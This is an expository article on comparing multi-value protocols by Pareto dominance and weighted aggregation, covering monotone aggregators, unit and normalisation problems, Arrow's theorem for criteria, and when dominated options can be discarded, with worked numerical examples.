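# Pareto dominance and weighted aggregation as ways of comparing protocols that serve several values

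## What does it mean for one protocol to dominate another?

One protocol Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Weighted aggregation instead combines a protocol's scores on all the values into a single total and ranks protocols by that total. It can rank or tie every pair of protocols, including the many pairs that dominance leaves unranked, but someone must first decide how much of one value is worth how much of another.

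A protocol is a procedure, fixed in advance, that specifies what to do in each situation. A website's login procedure, for example, specifies what happens when a user types the right password, types the wrong one five times, or has lost the phone that receives the code. Other examples are a consensus algorithm, by which a group of computers agree on one shared record even if some of them crash, and a hospital's rule for the order in which nurses see arriving patients. The designer chooses the protocol before knowing which situations will come up, so its score has to summarize its performance across all of them, for instance as an average or a worst case.

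Most protocols serve several values, and those values conflict. A stricter login keeps out more intruders but also locks out more account owners. Break-ins per year and minutes lost per user have no common unit, so someone must supply a rate of exchange before they can be added. Market prices sometimes provide one, but often there is no market. Koopmans (1951), in *Efficient Allocation of Resources*, gave the example of a railway deciding where to send its empty cars. No market sets different prices for an empty car in different places, so the railway has to work out the allocation explicitly. In other cases the decision-maker hasn't settled on a rate, or the members of a committee agree on which values matter but not on how much weight each should get.

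### The definitions

A value is one respect in which a decision-maker judges protocols, scored so that higher is better. Where less is better, as with delay or cost, the score is the negative of the quantity. Koopmans did this for production, counting outputs as positive flows and inputs as negative ones. A plant that cuts its labour from 10 units to 8 therefore moves from −10 to −8, which is an increase.

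With *n* values, the value vector of a protocol P is the list of its scores, v(P) = (v₁(P), …, vₙ(P)). Two relations between protocols follow:

- P is at least as good as Q on every value if vᵢ(P) ≥ vᵢ(Q) for every i.
- P Pareto-dominates Q, or simply dominates it, if P is at least as good as Q on every value and vⱼ(P) > vⱼ(Q) for at least one j.

The two relations differ only when P and Q have identical value vectors, in which case each is at least as good as the other on every value and neither dominates. A third, more demanding relation requires P to score higher than Q on every value. Ehrgott (2012), in *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization*, uses a separate sign for each of the three relations (≦, ≤ and <). Readers moving between textbooks need to check which one an author means by "dominates".

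A protocol is Pareto-optimal if no available protocol dominates it. The Pareto frontier is the set of all Pareto-optimal protocols. Other authors call these protocols "efficient", "noninferior", "nondominated" or "admissible". These words are perhaps less misleading than "optimal", because a frontier can contain many protocols, few of them good.

### Four protocols compared

Suppose a decision-maker has four protocols to choose from and cares about two values. They might be login procedures, with security as the first value and ease of use as the second, though any two values would do. Protocol A scores (10, 1), B scores (1, 10), C scores (5, 5) and D scores (4, 4). Four protocols make six pairs:

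| Pair | First value | Second value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A higher, 10 to 1 | B higher, 10 to 1 | unranked |
| A and C | A higher, 10 to 5 | C higher, 5 to 1 | unranked |
| A and D | A higher, 10 to 4 | D higher, 4 to 1 | unranked |
| B and C | C higher, 5 to 1 | B higher, 10 to 5 | unranked |
| B and D | D higher, 4 to 1 | B higher, 10 to 4 | unranked |
| C and D | C higher, 5 to 4 | C higher, 5 to 4 | C dominates D |

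The frontier therefore consists of A, B and C. D is excluded only because C dominates it. A and B are also Pareto-optimal, but neither dominates D. If C became unavailable, D would become Pareto-optimal with its scores unchanged. A new protocol scoring (10, 10) would dominate all four and be the only one on the frontier. So whether a protocol is Pareto-optimal depends on its competitors as well as its own scores.

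Dominance is transitive: if P dominates Q and Q dominates R, then P dominates R. P scores at least as high as Q on every value, and Q scores at least as high as R, so P scores at least as high as R. P also beats R on any value where it beats Q, because R scores no higher than Q there. For example, C dominates a protocol scoring (5, 4) because it ties on the first value and scores higher on the second. That protocol dominates D because it scores higher on the first value and ties on the second, so C dominates D. Transitivity also rules out cycles, since a protocol in a cycle would have to score higher than itself on some value.

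Dominance leaves some pairs of protocols unranked, so mathematicians call it a partial order. Unranked does not mean equally good. In the example, A is unranked against both C and D. If unranked protocols were equally good, C and D would both be as good as A, and hence as good as each other, yet C dominates D. Small improvements also show the difference. If A improves from (10, 1) to (10, 2), the new version dominates the old one but is still unranked against C. If A and C had been equally good, any improvement to A would have made it better than C.

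Voorneveld showed in *Characterization of Pareto dominance* (2003) that dominance is the only nontrivial partial order on finite lists of real numbers with a certain set of intuitive properties. Using a different nontrivial partial order to compare value vectors without weights therefore means giving up at least one of those properties.

### What the test requires

To apply the test, a decision-maker needs a list of values and the order of the protocols on each one, but not the sizes of the scores. Replacing each score in the example with its rank on that value, from 4 for the best protocol to 1 for the worst, gives the vectors A (4, 1), B (1, 4), C (3, 3) and D (2, 2) and leaves all six results in the table unchanged. Squaring the scores on one value but not the other, or measuring delay in hours instead of seconds, would also leave them unchanged. The decision-maker does not have to say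 what a point on either scale means or compare a gain in security with a loss in ease of use.

Totals are more sensitive than dominance to the spacing of the scores. An aggregator is a function that turns a value vector into one number, which determines the protocol's place in the ranking. The weighted sum is the aggregator that multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds the results: w₁v₁(P) + … + wₙvₙ(P). With both weights equal to 1, the original scores put A and B joint first on 11, ahead of C on 10 and D on 8. With ranks in place of the scores, C comes first on 6, A and B follow on 5, and D has 4. C moves from third place to first even though the order of the protocols on safety and on ease of use is unchanged and only the spacing of the numbers differs.

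Dominance depends on the list of values being complete. Suppose the decision-maker also cares about cost, and D is cheaper than C. Then C no longer dominates D, and a decision-maker who had left cost off the list would have discarded D by mistake. Adding a value can undo dominance, but it can't rank two protocols that each beat the other on some value, so A and C stay unranked whatever values are added. A new value can, however, separate two protocols that were tied on all the old ones. Listing the same value twice distorts a weighted sum by doubling that value's weight, but it doesn't affect dominance, because the duplicate only repeats a comparison already made.

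### Values and persons

Economists mostly apply the definition to people. The entries in the vector are then different people's welfare levels, and one arrangement dominates another if somebody is better off under it and nobody is worse off. CORE Econ's *Evaluating outcomes*, a section of an economics textbook, describes two farmers, Anil and Bala, who each choose between integrated pest control and a pesticide called Toxic Tide. If both use integrated control, each gets 3. If both use the pesticide, each gets 2. If only one uses the pesticide, that farmer gets 4 and the other gets 1. With Anil's payoff first, the four outcomes are (3, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) and (1, 4). These are the same as the rank vectors of C, D, A and B, so the results are also the same. The outcome (3, 3) dominates (2, 2), and every other pair is unranked.

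The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the reasons for accepting dominance differ. Between persons, dominance appeals for much the same reason as unanimity. Moving from (2, 2) to (3, 3) gives neither farmer grounds for complaint, and endorsing the move requires no view on how to weigh one farmer's gain against the other's loss. CORE Econ call the criterion "cautious" for this reason. A single decision-maker comparing her own values has nobody else's consent to consider, so the justification has to be that she always wants more of each value when the others are held fixed. This claim about her preferences can be false. A bank might prefer a login with a little friction because it thinks customers distrust one that lets them in instantly. If so, it was a mistake to score more ease of use as better, and dominance on those scores is no reason to choose a protocol.

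A standard objection to dominance between persons, that it ignores fairness, has no direct counterpart for values. The outcome (1, 4) is Pareto efficient, although Anil may well think it unfair, and CORE Econ point out that a distribution of food can be efficient even if it leaves some people starving, so long as somebody enjoys every bit of the food. By contrast, nobody is wronged when a protocol scores 10 on security and 1 on ease of use, unless the low score stands for harm to particular people. A decision-maker who prefers the balanced C to the lopsided A needs some other reason, such as that an almost unusable login is worth little however secure it is.

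In practice, a single decision-maker who sees that C dominates D can choose C, but Anil and Bala cannot, since each controls only his own field. Each does better with the pesticide whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 1). If they choose separately and consider only their own payoffs, the outcome is therefore (2, 2), the only one of the four that another dominates.

### Origins

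The idea was first applied to people. In 1881 Francis Ysidro Edgeworth studied two people bargaining over an exchange and looked for terms from which no small change would benefit both. Vilfredo Pareto stated the idea for a whole community in 1906. In the passage that Ehrgott quotes, a community's members enjoy maximum "ophelimity" (Pareto's word for utility) when any very small move from their position pleases some of them and displeases others. The modern definition compares a position with every available alternative, not just nearby ones.

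On Ehrgott's account, multi-objective optimisation, the mathematics of pursuing several goals at once, took shape only in the 1940s, although textbooks often trace it back to these two men. Its founders worked with the concept of Pareto-optimality without using Pareto's name. Koopmans set aside how income should be distributed among people and asked which combinations of goods an economy could produce without waste. He called a combination efficient if no other attainable one has at least as much of every good and more of some good, with inputs counted as negative. This is the definition of Pareto-optimality with goods in place of values.

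Kuhn and Tucker's *Nonlinear Programming*, presented at Berkeley in 1950 and published in 1951 (Cottle 2012), went further by replacing goods with arbitrary functions. Its "vector maximum problem" is to find a point that satisfies the constraints and whose list of function values no other such point dominates. Kuhn and Tucker credited the concept to Koopmans. The name has a separate origin, which Ehrgott traces to a 1950 book on welfare economics by I. M. D. Little, where it appears as "Pareto 'optimum'". The earliest journal articles on optimisation in which Ehrgott could find the term date from 1970.

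Kuhn and Tucker also connected dominance with weighted sums. They proved that, for concave functions and apart from certain borderline solutions, a point solves the vector problem exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of the functions for some positive weights. They interpreted the weights as prices for the goods produced.

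## What must a rule that combines several values satisfy?

A rule can combine scores by taking a weighted sum, taking the lowest score, multiplying the scores, or measuring how far a protocol falls short of a target. These rules often disagree. For protocols A (10, 1), B (1, 10) and C (5, 5), adding the scores puts A and B ahead of C, while multiplying them puts C ahead of A and B. At a minimum, a rule should never rank a protocol lower because one of its scores improved.

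### Weak and strict monotonicity

Write f(P) for the number that an aggregator f gives to protocol P. There are two ways to make the requirement exact:

- f is weakly monotone if f(P) ≥ f(Q) whenever P is at least as good as Q on every value.
- f is strictly monotone if f(P) > f(Q) whenever P dominates Q.

A strictly monotone aggregator is also weakly monotone. If P is at least as good as Q on every value, then either P dominates Q and gets a higher number, or their value vectors are identical and they get the same number. A weakly monotone aggregator need not be strictly monotone. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a function that assigns 0 to everything. This function is weakly monotone, but it gives all protocols the same number even when one dominates another.

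Strict monotonicity means that a dominated protocol never ties with or outranks the protocol that dominates it. If P dominates Q, ruling out f(Q) = f(P) and f(Q) > f(P) leaves only f(P) > f(Q), because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A strictly monotone aggregator therefore extends the Pareto order, meaning that it keeps every ranking dominance gives and also compares the pairs dominance leaves unranked. A weakly monotone aggregator may score a dominated protocol equal to its dominator, but never above it.

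Neither condition determines how to rank the pairs that dominance leaves unranked. If P does better than Q on one value and worse on another, a weighted sum with enough weight on the first value ranks P higher, and one with enough weight on the second ranks Q higher. Both sums are strictly monotone if all the weights are positive. So one protocol dominates another exactly when every strictly monotone aggregator ranks it higher.

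Several familiar rules violate strict monotonicity, including the minimum. Roijers and colleagues call this condition "quite a minimal constraint" and find it hard to think of a natural rule that violates it, yet they use the minimum as an example later in the same survey.

### Common rules tested

The four protocols are a poor test on their own, because C beats D on both values and even a crude rule will usually rank C higher. Weak and strict monotonicity differ when one protocol dominates another but ties with it on some value. The protocol scoring (5, 4), here called E, makes a better test because C dominates E and E dominates D, each by scoring higher on only one value. A strictly monotone rule must rank C above E and E above D.

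| Rule | A (10, 1) | B (1, 10) | C (5, 5) | E (5, 4) | D (4, 4) | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, weights 1 and 1 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | strictly |
| Sum, weights 1 and 0 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | weakly |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | weakly |
| Minimum plus 0.01 × sum | 1.11 | 1.11 | 5.10 | 4.09 | 4.08 | strictly |
| Minus the Chebyshev distance from (10, 10) | −9 | −9 | −5 | −6 | −6 | weakly |
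| Product | 10 | 10 | 25 | 20 | 16 | strictly, if all scores are positive |
| Lexicographic, first value first | 1st | 5th | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | strictly |
| Pass if both scores are at least 4 | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass | weakly |

In a weighted sum, the gap between the totals of P and Q is the sum of the terms wᵢ(vᵢ(P) − vᵢ(Q)). If P dominates Q and every weight is positive, no term is negative and at least one is positive, so P has the higher total. A zero weight can make the only positive term zero and leave the totals tied, as happens with C and E when the second value has zero weight.

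**The minimum.** Raising a score that isn't the lowest doesn't change the minimum, so E ties with D despite its higher first score. Adding a small multiple of the sum to the minimum breaks the tie in E's favor. The multiple has to be small if the lowest score is still to count most. In the example, A and B overtake C once the multiple exceeds 4. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2025) describes a general form that mixes an average with a minimum, and calls the two parts "common interest" and "minority interest". Another way to break the tie is leximin, which compares the lowest scores first, then the second-lowest if those tie, and so on. Leximin puts E above D because their lowest scores are both 4 and E's other score is higher.

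**Chebyshev distance.** The decision-maker chooses a reference point, usually an ideal pair of scores. The rule ranks each protocol by the negative of its largest weighted distance from that point on any single value. With equal weights and the reference point (10, 10), the largest distance is always on the value with the lowest score, so the ranking is the same as the minimum's and E again ties with D. Roijers and colleagues make the rule strict by also subtracting a small multiple of the sum of the weighted distances. With a multiple of 0.01, E gets −6.11 and D gets −6.12.

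The reference point must also be at least as good as every available protocol on every value. If the decision-maker sets it at (4, 4), D ranks first with a distance of 0, ahead of C with a distance of 1, because the rule treats exceeding the reference point as an error. The rule is then not even weakly monotone.

Multiplying the scores gives a higher result when any one score rises, as long as the others are positive. If a score can be zero, the product is only weakly monotone, since (0, 4) and (0, 7) both give 0. If scores can be negative, the product can reverse dominance, because (−1, −1) dominates (−2, −3) but gives 1 where (−2, −3) gives 6. A decision-maker who scores costs as negative numbers must therefore rescore them before multiplying. Emmerich and Deutz describe a version from industrial quality control, which gives each value a desirability between 0 and 1 and takes the geometric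 mean. In the one-sided form, desirability is 0 below a set minimum and 1 from a set target upwards. Improvements beyond the target therefore don't raise the result, so this version is only weakly monotone in the original scores.

Lexicographic order compares protocols on the most important value and turns to the next one only to break a tie. If P dominates Q, P is higher on the first value where they differ, so the rule ranks P above Q. The rule is a ranking rather than an aggregator, and if the values can be any real numbers, no real-valued function reproduces it. Suppose some function f did so for two values. For each number x, the protocol (x, 1) ranks above (x, 0), so some fraction lies in the gap between f(x, 0) and f(x, 1). For any larger number y, (y, 0) ranks above (x, 1), so the gaps for x and y don't overlap and contain different fractions. Every real number would then have its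 own fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions. Coarse scores avoid this problem. If both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, eleven times the first plus the second gives the lexicographic order exactly.

A rule that passes or fails protocols by thresholds is weakly monotone, because raising a score can never turn a pass into a fail. It is also the only rule in the table that ties C with D, even though C is better on both values. A common refinement maximises one value subject to a minimum on the others, but Emmerich and Deutz warn that this method too can return a dominated protocol. Here, requiring at least 4 on the second value excludes A, which scores 1, and maximising the first value then leaves C and E tied.

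A tie like this is a problem when a program returns a single winner. If C were unavailable, E and D would tie for first under the minimum, and the program might return D. Checking the winners for dominance removes the problem. The next section covers when it is safe to discard dominated protocols before applying any rule.

### Units and zero points

A strictly monotonic rule can still depend on an arbitrary choice of units. With equal weights, A and B tie on 11. If the second value is measured in units a tenth of the size, every score on it becomes ten times larger, and the totals become 20 for A, 101 for B, 55 for C and 44 for D. B now wins outright and A drops from joint first to last, below even D, although the protocols and the dominance relations between them haven't changed.

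The decision-maker has to divide the second weight by ten to restore the old totals. A weight is therefore a rate per unit. In Roijers and colleagues' example of a mine that produces several minerals, the weights are the prices per kilo. "Security counts twice as much as ease of use" has no definite meaning until somebody fixes the units of both.

The product does not have this problem. Multiplying every second score by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the ranking stays C, D, then A and B together. But the ranking by product depends on where each scale has its zero. Adding 10 to every first score changes the products to 20, 110, 75 and 56 for A, B, C and D, which moves B from joint last to first. The same change adds 10 to every protocol's sum, so the ranking by sum stays the same.

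Multiplying the scores still requires weights, in the form of exponents. Cubing the first score before multiplying gives 1,000 for A and 625 for C, so A wins. The exponents act as weights because the logarithm of the product is a sum of the logarithms of the scores, each multiplied by its exponent.

### Rescaling to the observed range

People often deal with arbitrary units by rescaling each value so that the worst available protocol gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then adding the scores. This removes the units but makes the result depend on which protocols are being compared.

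If protocol P scores (10, 4) and protocol Q scores (6, 7), each is best on one value and worst on the other. After rescaling, P has (1, 0) and Q has (0, 1), so they tie.

Adding a protocol that both P and Q dominate can determine which of them wins, even though the added protocol comes last. If we add one that scores (6, 0), the first value still runs from 6 to 10, but the second now runs from 0 to 7. P's second score becomes 4/7 instead of 0, and P wins by about 1.57 to 1. If we instead add one that scores (0, 4), the first value runs from 0 to 10 and the second from 4 to 7. Q's first score becomes 0.6 instead of 0, and Q wins by 1.6 to 1.

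Within any one list, the method is a weighted sum with positive weights and is strictly monotone. Each value's weight is one divided by its observed range, so widening the range lowers the weight. A supplier can therefore make P win by submitting a second bid that has no chance itself. Deleting dominated protocols before rescaling would restore the tie in both cases, but it doesn't work in general, because adding (11, 0), which nothing dominates, also puts P first. It is safer to fix the ends of each scale before seeing the list, for instance at the worst tolerable and best conceivable scores.

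This still doesn't explain why the full length of one scale should be worth as much as the full length of another. *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering* (Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer, 2013) argues that normalisation in general moves the problem of comparing values from the aggregation to the normalising step.

### Arrow's theorem for values

Could a rule do without units altogether and use only the order of the protocols on each value, as dominance does? Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1950, shows how little such a rule can achieve. Arrow was concerned with voters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, he gave his rules only each voter's ranking because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Jacobs and colleagues restate his conditions for the criteria by which engineers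 judge designs. In the terms used here, with at least two values and at least three protocols, they are:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule works whatever the ranking on each value turns out to be.
- *Ordering.* The result is a complete and transitive ranking, with ties allowed.
- *Weak Pareto.* If P scores higher than Q on every value, P ranks above Q.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The overall order of P and Q depends only on how P and Q compare on each value, and not on any other protocol.
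- *Non-dictatorship.* No single value settles the overall order whenever it ranks one protocol above another.

Weak Pareto is weaker than strict monotonicity because it does not apply when two protocols tie on some value. Arrow proved that even with this weaker requirement, no rule meets all five conditions.

To see why, suppose there are two values, and X is higher than Y on the first and lower on the second. The rule must put X above Y, put Y above X, or tie them, and by independence the result must be the same wherever a third protocol Z stands on the two values.

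Suppose the rule puts X above Y when X ranks higher on the first value and Y ranks higher on the second. Now let the order on the first value be X, Y, Z and on the second Y, Z, X. The rule puts X above Y by supposition and Y above Z by weak Pareto, so it puts X above Z by transitivity. But X ranks above Z only on the first value, so the first value decides this pair too. Repeating the argument with the protocols in other positions shows that the first value decides every pair, which makes it a dictator. If the rule instead puts Y above X, the same argument makes the second value the dictator.

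A tie between X and Y leads to a contradiction when the first value ranks X above Y and the second ranks Y above X. If the orders are Z, X, Y on the first value and Y, Z, X on the second, the rule must rank Z above X by weak Pareto, and therefore above Y, which ties with X. If the orders are X, Z, Y and Y, X, Z, it must rank X above Z, and therefore Y above Z. But Z is higher than Y on the first value and lower on the second in both cases, so independence requires the same ranking of Z and Y in both.

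If we know only how each value ranks two protocols, we can't distinguish a large gain on one value and a small loss on another from a small gain and a large loss. The size of the difference can't decide a conflict between values, so the same value has to win every time.

Each condition can be given up, and familiar rules give up different ones:

- Lexicographic order gives up non-dictatorship. Its first value prevails wherever it isn't tied.
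- A rule that ties everything meets the other conditions but breaks weak Pareto.
- Treating all unranked pairs as ties, which Amartya Sen studied as the "Pareto-extension rule", gives up full transitivity, since A would tie with both C and D.
- Adding up ranks, known as the Borda count, gives up independence.

The running example shows the Borda count's failure. C led on ranks with 6 points to 5 each for A and B, but only because the comparison included D, which C dominates. If D is removed and the remaining three are ranked from 3 down to 1, each has 4 points.

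Dym, Wood and Scott (2002), in *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, show that the pairwise comparison charts many designers use give the same results as the Borda count. They accept that losing independence is devastating in theory but doubt that it matters as much in practice. Their view is reasonable unless somebody has an interest in padding the list of options, in which case it is risky.

*Ordering by Unanimity* (Canidio 2026) proposes a protocol that faces such an adversary. It decides the order in which a blockchain, a ledger shared by many applications, executes its transactions. The protocol combines the rankings of the applications, which resemble voters more than values. If all the applications that two transactions have in common agree on which should go first, the protocol follows them. Otherwise it uses a default order. Because different applications judge different pairs, the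 orderings they agree on can form a cycle, which the protocol breaks by moving some transactions later. It satisfies the Pareto condition, has no dictator and always returns a complete order, but it violates independence. Canidio points out that an attacker can therefore change the order of other people's transactions by inserting new ones that create a cycle. He proves that certain transactions are safe from this attack, including any that use only one application that has expressed preferences.

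### What richer measurement allows

Sen recast Arrow's result as one about information. If a rule may use more than how the protocols rank on each value, some of the rules that Arrow's result excluded become available again. Which ones depends on what kinds of comparison the scores support.

| What the scores support | A rule this allows | Changes of scale that leave its ranking alone |
|---|---|---|
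| Comparing levels across values: is 5 on security better than 4 on ease of use? | minimum, leximin | the same increasing transformation of all the values |
| Comparing differences across values: is a gain of one point on security worth a loss of one on ease of use? | weighted sum | a separate shift of zero for each value, and one change of unit for all |
| Comparing ratios within each value, with all scores positive | product | a separate change of unit for each value |

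Jacobs and colleagues collect the proofs. Hammond showed in 1976 that some rules can meet Arrow's conditions if levels are comparable across values. D'Aspremont and Gevers showed the same for comparable differences in 1977, and Roberts showed in 1980 that comparable ratios allow still more rules.

Measuring each value more finely does not by itself remove the impossibility. Hylland proved in 1980 that it remains when differences within each value are meaningful but nothing links the unit of one value to the unit of another. The tenfold change of units above illustrates why. It made B beat A in the sum, so the sum cannot be the rule if the ranking must not depend on such changes. Tsui and Weymark extended the impossibility to ratio scales in 1997, with an exception for nonnegative or positive scores, for which the product is a possible rule.

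Many protocols serve values that can be measured on good physical scales, such as delay in seconds or failures per year. These scales have natural zeros and meaningful ratios, so Arrow's purely ordinal starting point discards information that the designer has. Jacobs and colleagues reply that what counts is how good a design is, and that judgements of worth rarely form a ratio scale. For example, halving a delay from two seconds to one may matter a great deal to users, while halving it again may not matter at all.

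They also doubt that values in engineering are often comparable. Their example is a product whose strength can't fall below a certain level, however much faster or cheaper production becomes, because the product would fail and be worthless. This seems to show only that the rate of exchange between strength and cost isn't constant. That counts against a plain weighted sum, but a threshold or a curved scale for strength can represent it. Their other example is harder to answer. People treat some moral values as "protected" and refuse to trade them at any rate. A designer who accepts that refusal as it stands has to use constraints or a lexicographic priority. If values can be compared, the choice of particular weights still needs its own justification, which a later section discusses.

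### Engineering design and theory choice

Engineers accept Arrow's theorem but have argued since the 1990s about whether its conditions describe their work. Hazelrigg claimed in 1996 that it undermined several popular design methods, and Jacobs and colleagues point out that his argument was about combining the preferences of different customers. Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, replied that the theorem has "only indirect application" to engineering design. They argued that a design decision combines criteria, even when many people take part in it. Franssen answered in 2005 that combining criteria has the same structure as combining people's preferences, and that the theorem applies to both.

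*Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem stretching to other fields* (Gaertner, 2018) reports Scott and Antonsson's argument that engineering variables almost always have an external scale and that nearly every requirement takes one of three forms: less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better. They concluded that the rankings are commonly "single-peaked", which would mean that Arrow's unrestricted domain is too strong a condition. Single-peakedness does avoid Arrow's impossibility result if the protocols can be put in a single order along which the score on each value rises to a peak and then falls. With an odd number of values, ranking each pair of protocols by the majority of values then produces no cycles.

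But all the values must share the same line, and three simple requirements can fail to. Gaertner describes design options of increasing power, judged on weight, power-to-weight ratio and cost. From best to worst, three of them come out as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (less is better) | low power | medium power | high power |
| Power-to-weight (more is better) | medium power | high power | low power |
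| Cost (less is better) | high power | low power | medium power |

The low-power option beats the medium one on weight and cost. The medium one beats the high-power option on weight and power-to-weight. The high-power option beats the low one on power-to-weight and cost. Each criterion gives a consistent ranking, but choosing by majority of criteria produces a cycle. This example answers the argument from single peaks but not the point about external scales. That point is the better reason to resist Arrow's theorem, though only for designers who are also willing to compare one scale with another. Jacobs and colleagues trace much of the dispute to different assumptions about comparability. When Keeney, a decision analyst, complained in 2009 that Hazelrigg and Franssen had misinterpreted Arrow, he was assuming comparable utilities and they were not.

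Philosophers of science have debated a similar question. Thomas Kuhn held that scientists judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that no neutral algorithm combines the five. He meant that there are several reasonable algorithms, since scientists can weigh the criteria differently. Samir Okasha argued in 2011 that if we treat the criteria as the voters in Arrow's theorem, there is no acceptable algorithm at all.

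As Gaertner recounts, the proposed solutions drop different conditions. Morreau rejects unrestricted domain because he thinks the possible rankings of theories are less varied than it requires. Weber accepts a dictator and proposes fruitfulness for the role. Okasha prefers richer information, and his main example is Bayesian inference, which multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability of the evidence given that theory. This is the product rule applied to two values with meaningful ratios. Stegenga objects that these probabilities measure how good a theory is after the fact, whereas Kuhn's criteria are among the things that make it good. Stegenga adds that scientists usually have only rankings for those criteria, with no common scale. Gaertner and Wüthrich try to supply such a scale by grading theories on every criterion in the same verbal terms. Their method works only if a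 given grade for simplicity means as much as the same grade for accuracy, which is the kind of comparison Stegenga thinks scientists usually can't make.

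## When is it enough to consider only Pareto-optimal protocols?

Designers often have to shorten a list of protocols before they know how they will combine the values. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system whose operator wants to keep down both travel times and pollution. The operator buys pollution credits at a constantly changing price, and the system may be too complex to replan every day. The operator can instead prepare a set of plans that includes a best one for each possible price. In other cases, a committee never agrees on how much of one value to trade for another and picks from the shortlist by judgement. In both cases, whoever draws up the shortlist would like to leave out the dominated protocols. Whether that is safe depends on the aggregator and, if there are infinitely many protocols, on the set of protocols as well.

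### The theorem

An aggregator f ranks a protocol first if no available protocol gets a higher number. Several protocols can tie for first.

- If f is strictly monotone, every protocol that it ranks first is Pareto-optimal.
- If f is weakly monotone and ranks at least one protocol first, then it ranks some Pareto-optimal protocol first, provided that every dominated protocol has a Pareto-optimal dominator.

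Under a strictly monotone aggregator f, a dominated protocol P never ranks first, because f(Q) > f(P) for any Q that dominates it. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, give this proof for controllers that incur several kinds of long-run cost. The proof doesn't require a weighted sum, so it covers their example of hardware that ages disproportionately fast as it communicates more often, an effect that fixed weights can't represent.

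If a weakly monotone aggregator f ranks a protocol P first, then at least one protocol that f ranks first is Pareto-optimal. This is immediate if P is Pareto-optimal. Otherwise, some Pareto-optimal Q dominates P, so f(Q) ≥ f(P). Since no protocol scores higher than P, f(Q) = f(P) and Q also ranks first.

The constant aggregator shows how much weaker this conclusion is. It gives A (10, 1), B (1, 10), C (5, 5) and D (4, 4) the same number, so all four rank first. A, B and C are Pareto-optimal, consistent with the theorem, but C dominates D. A decision-maker who searches only the frontier still gets the highest number available, while one who searches the whole list might choose D. If a weakly monotone aggregator ranks exactly one protocol first, that protocol must be Pareto-optimal, because any protocol that dominated it would also rank first.

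We have to assume something about the aggregator. Roijers and colleagues note that if it is not strictly monotone and we know nothing else about it, we have no basis for discarding any protocol. For example, an aggregator that takes the negative of the sum ranks D first.

### Does every dominated protocol have a Pareto-optimal dominator?

In a finite set, every dominated protocol is dominated by a Pareto-optimal one. From a dominated protocol, we can move to one that dominates it, and repeat this until we reach a protocol that nothing dominates. We must eventually reach one because the set is finite and dominance has no cycles, so we never return to an earlier protocol. This last protocol is Pareto-optimal, and by transitivity it dominates the one we started from.

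In an infinite set, the path may never end. Suppose the set consists of protocols S₁, S₂, S₃, …, where Sₙ scores 1 − 1/n on both values, so the first three score (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (2/3, 2/3). Each protocol is dominated by the next, so none is Pareto-optimal. A strictly monotone aggregator ranks none of them first, so the theorem holds for it but doesn't help. A weakly monotone aggregator that counts only the first value, and only up to 1/2, ties every protocol from S₂ onwards for first place. Since none of these is Pareto-optimal, the theorem's conclusion fails for this aggregator.

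A nonempty frontier can be more misleading than an empty one. If we add a protocol T that scores (2, 0), it is Pareto-optimal because no Sₙ reaches 2 on the first value, and it is the only protocol on the frontier. With weights of 0.1 and 1, T's total is 0.2, while S₂ has 0.55 and the later members of the series approach 1.1. Discarding the dominated protocols would leave only T, which has a lower total than every protocol in the series except S₁. A designer has to settle for a protocol close enough to the limit, such as S₁₀₀, which is within 0.01 of it on both values.

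This cannot happen if the set of available value vectors is compact, meaning that it is bounded and contains every vector it gets arbitrarily close to. Adding (1, 1) to the series would make it compact. To see why compactness is enough, suppose some protocol dominates P, and consider all the available protocols that are at least as good as P on every value. Their vectors also form a compact set, so one of them, Q, has the highest sum of scores. Nothing dominates Q, because a protocol that did would belong to the same group and have a higher sum. The protocol that dominates P is also in the group and has a higher sum than P, so Q must have a higher sum than P too. Since Q is at least as good as P on every value, Q dominates P.

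Designers usually choose settings, such as a timeout or a probability, which determine the scores. If the set of settings is compact and every score varies continuously with them, the set of value vectors is also compact. Without continuity, a compact set of settings may contain no best one. For example, suppose a network link carries traffic in proportion to its load but collapses at full load, so its score is t for any load t below 1 and zero at 1. No load in the compact set [0, 1] is then best.

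Luo and Pappas prove that the set of value vectors is compact for a large class of controllers. In their model, a system moves among finitely many states, and in each state the controller picks one of finitely many actions, possibly at random. There are infinitely many policies, but under a standard assumption about how the system moves between states, their vectors of average costs form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid that includes its boundary. Every dominated policy is therefore dominated by a Pareto-optimal one.

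The flat sides also narrow the search, because with K costs, the best policy under any strictly monotone rule is a combination of at most K deterministic Pareto-optimal policies. The frontier lies on the boundary of the polytope, whose faces have at most K − 1 dimensions, and any point on a face of d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 of its corners. Luo and Pappas apply this to a sensor that spends energy whenever it sends an estimate over an unreliable link, and find that each corner of the frontier is a threshold policy.

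### Optimal protocols for sharing a channel

Real protocols may also allow endless improvement. In contention resolution, several devices each need one time slot to themselves on a shared channel. In every slot, each device either transmits or stays idle, and a transmission succeeds only if no other device transmits. Wang (2024), in *Optimal Protocols for 2-Party Contention Resolution*, studies devices that all run the same protocol, start together and learn only whether their own attempts succeeded. To avoid colliding forever, they have to choose at random whether to transmit. Wang points out that there might be no best protocol, only an infinite succession of better ones.

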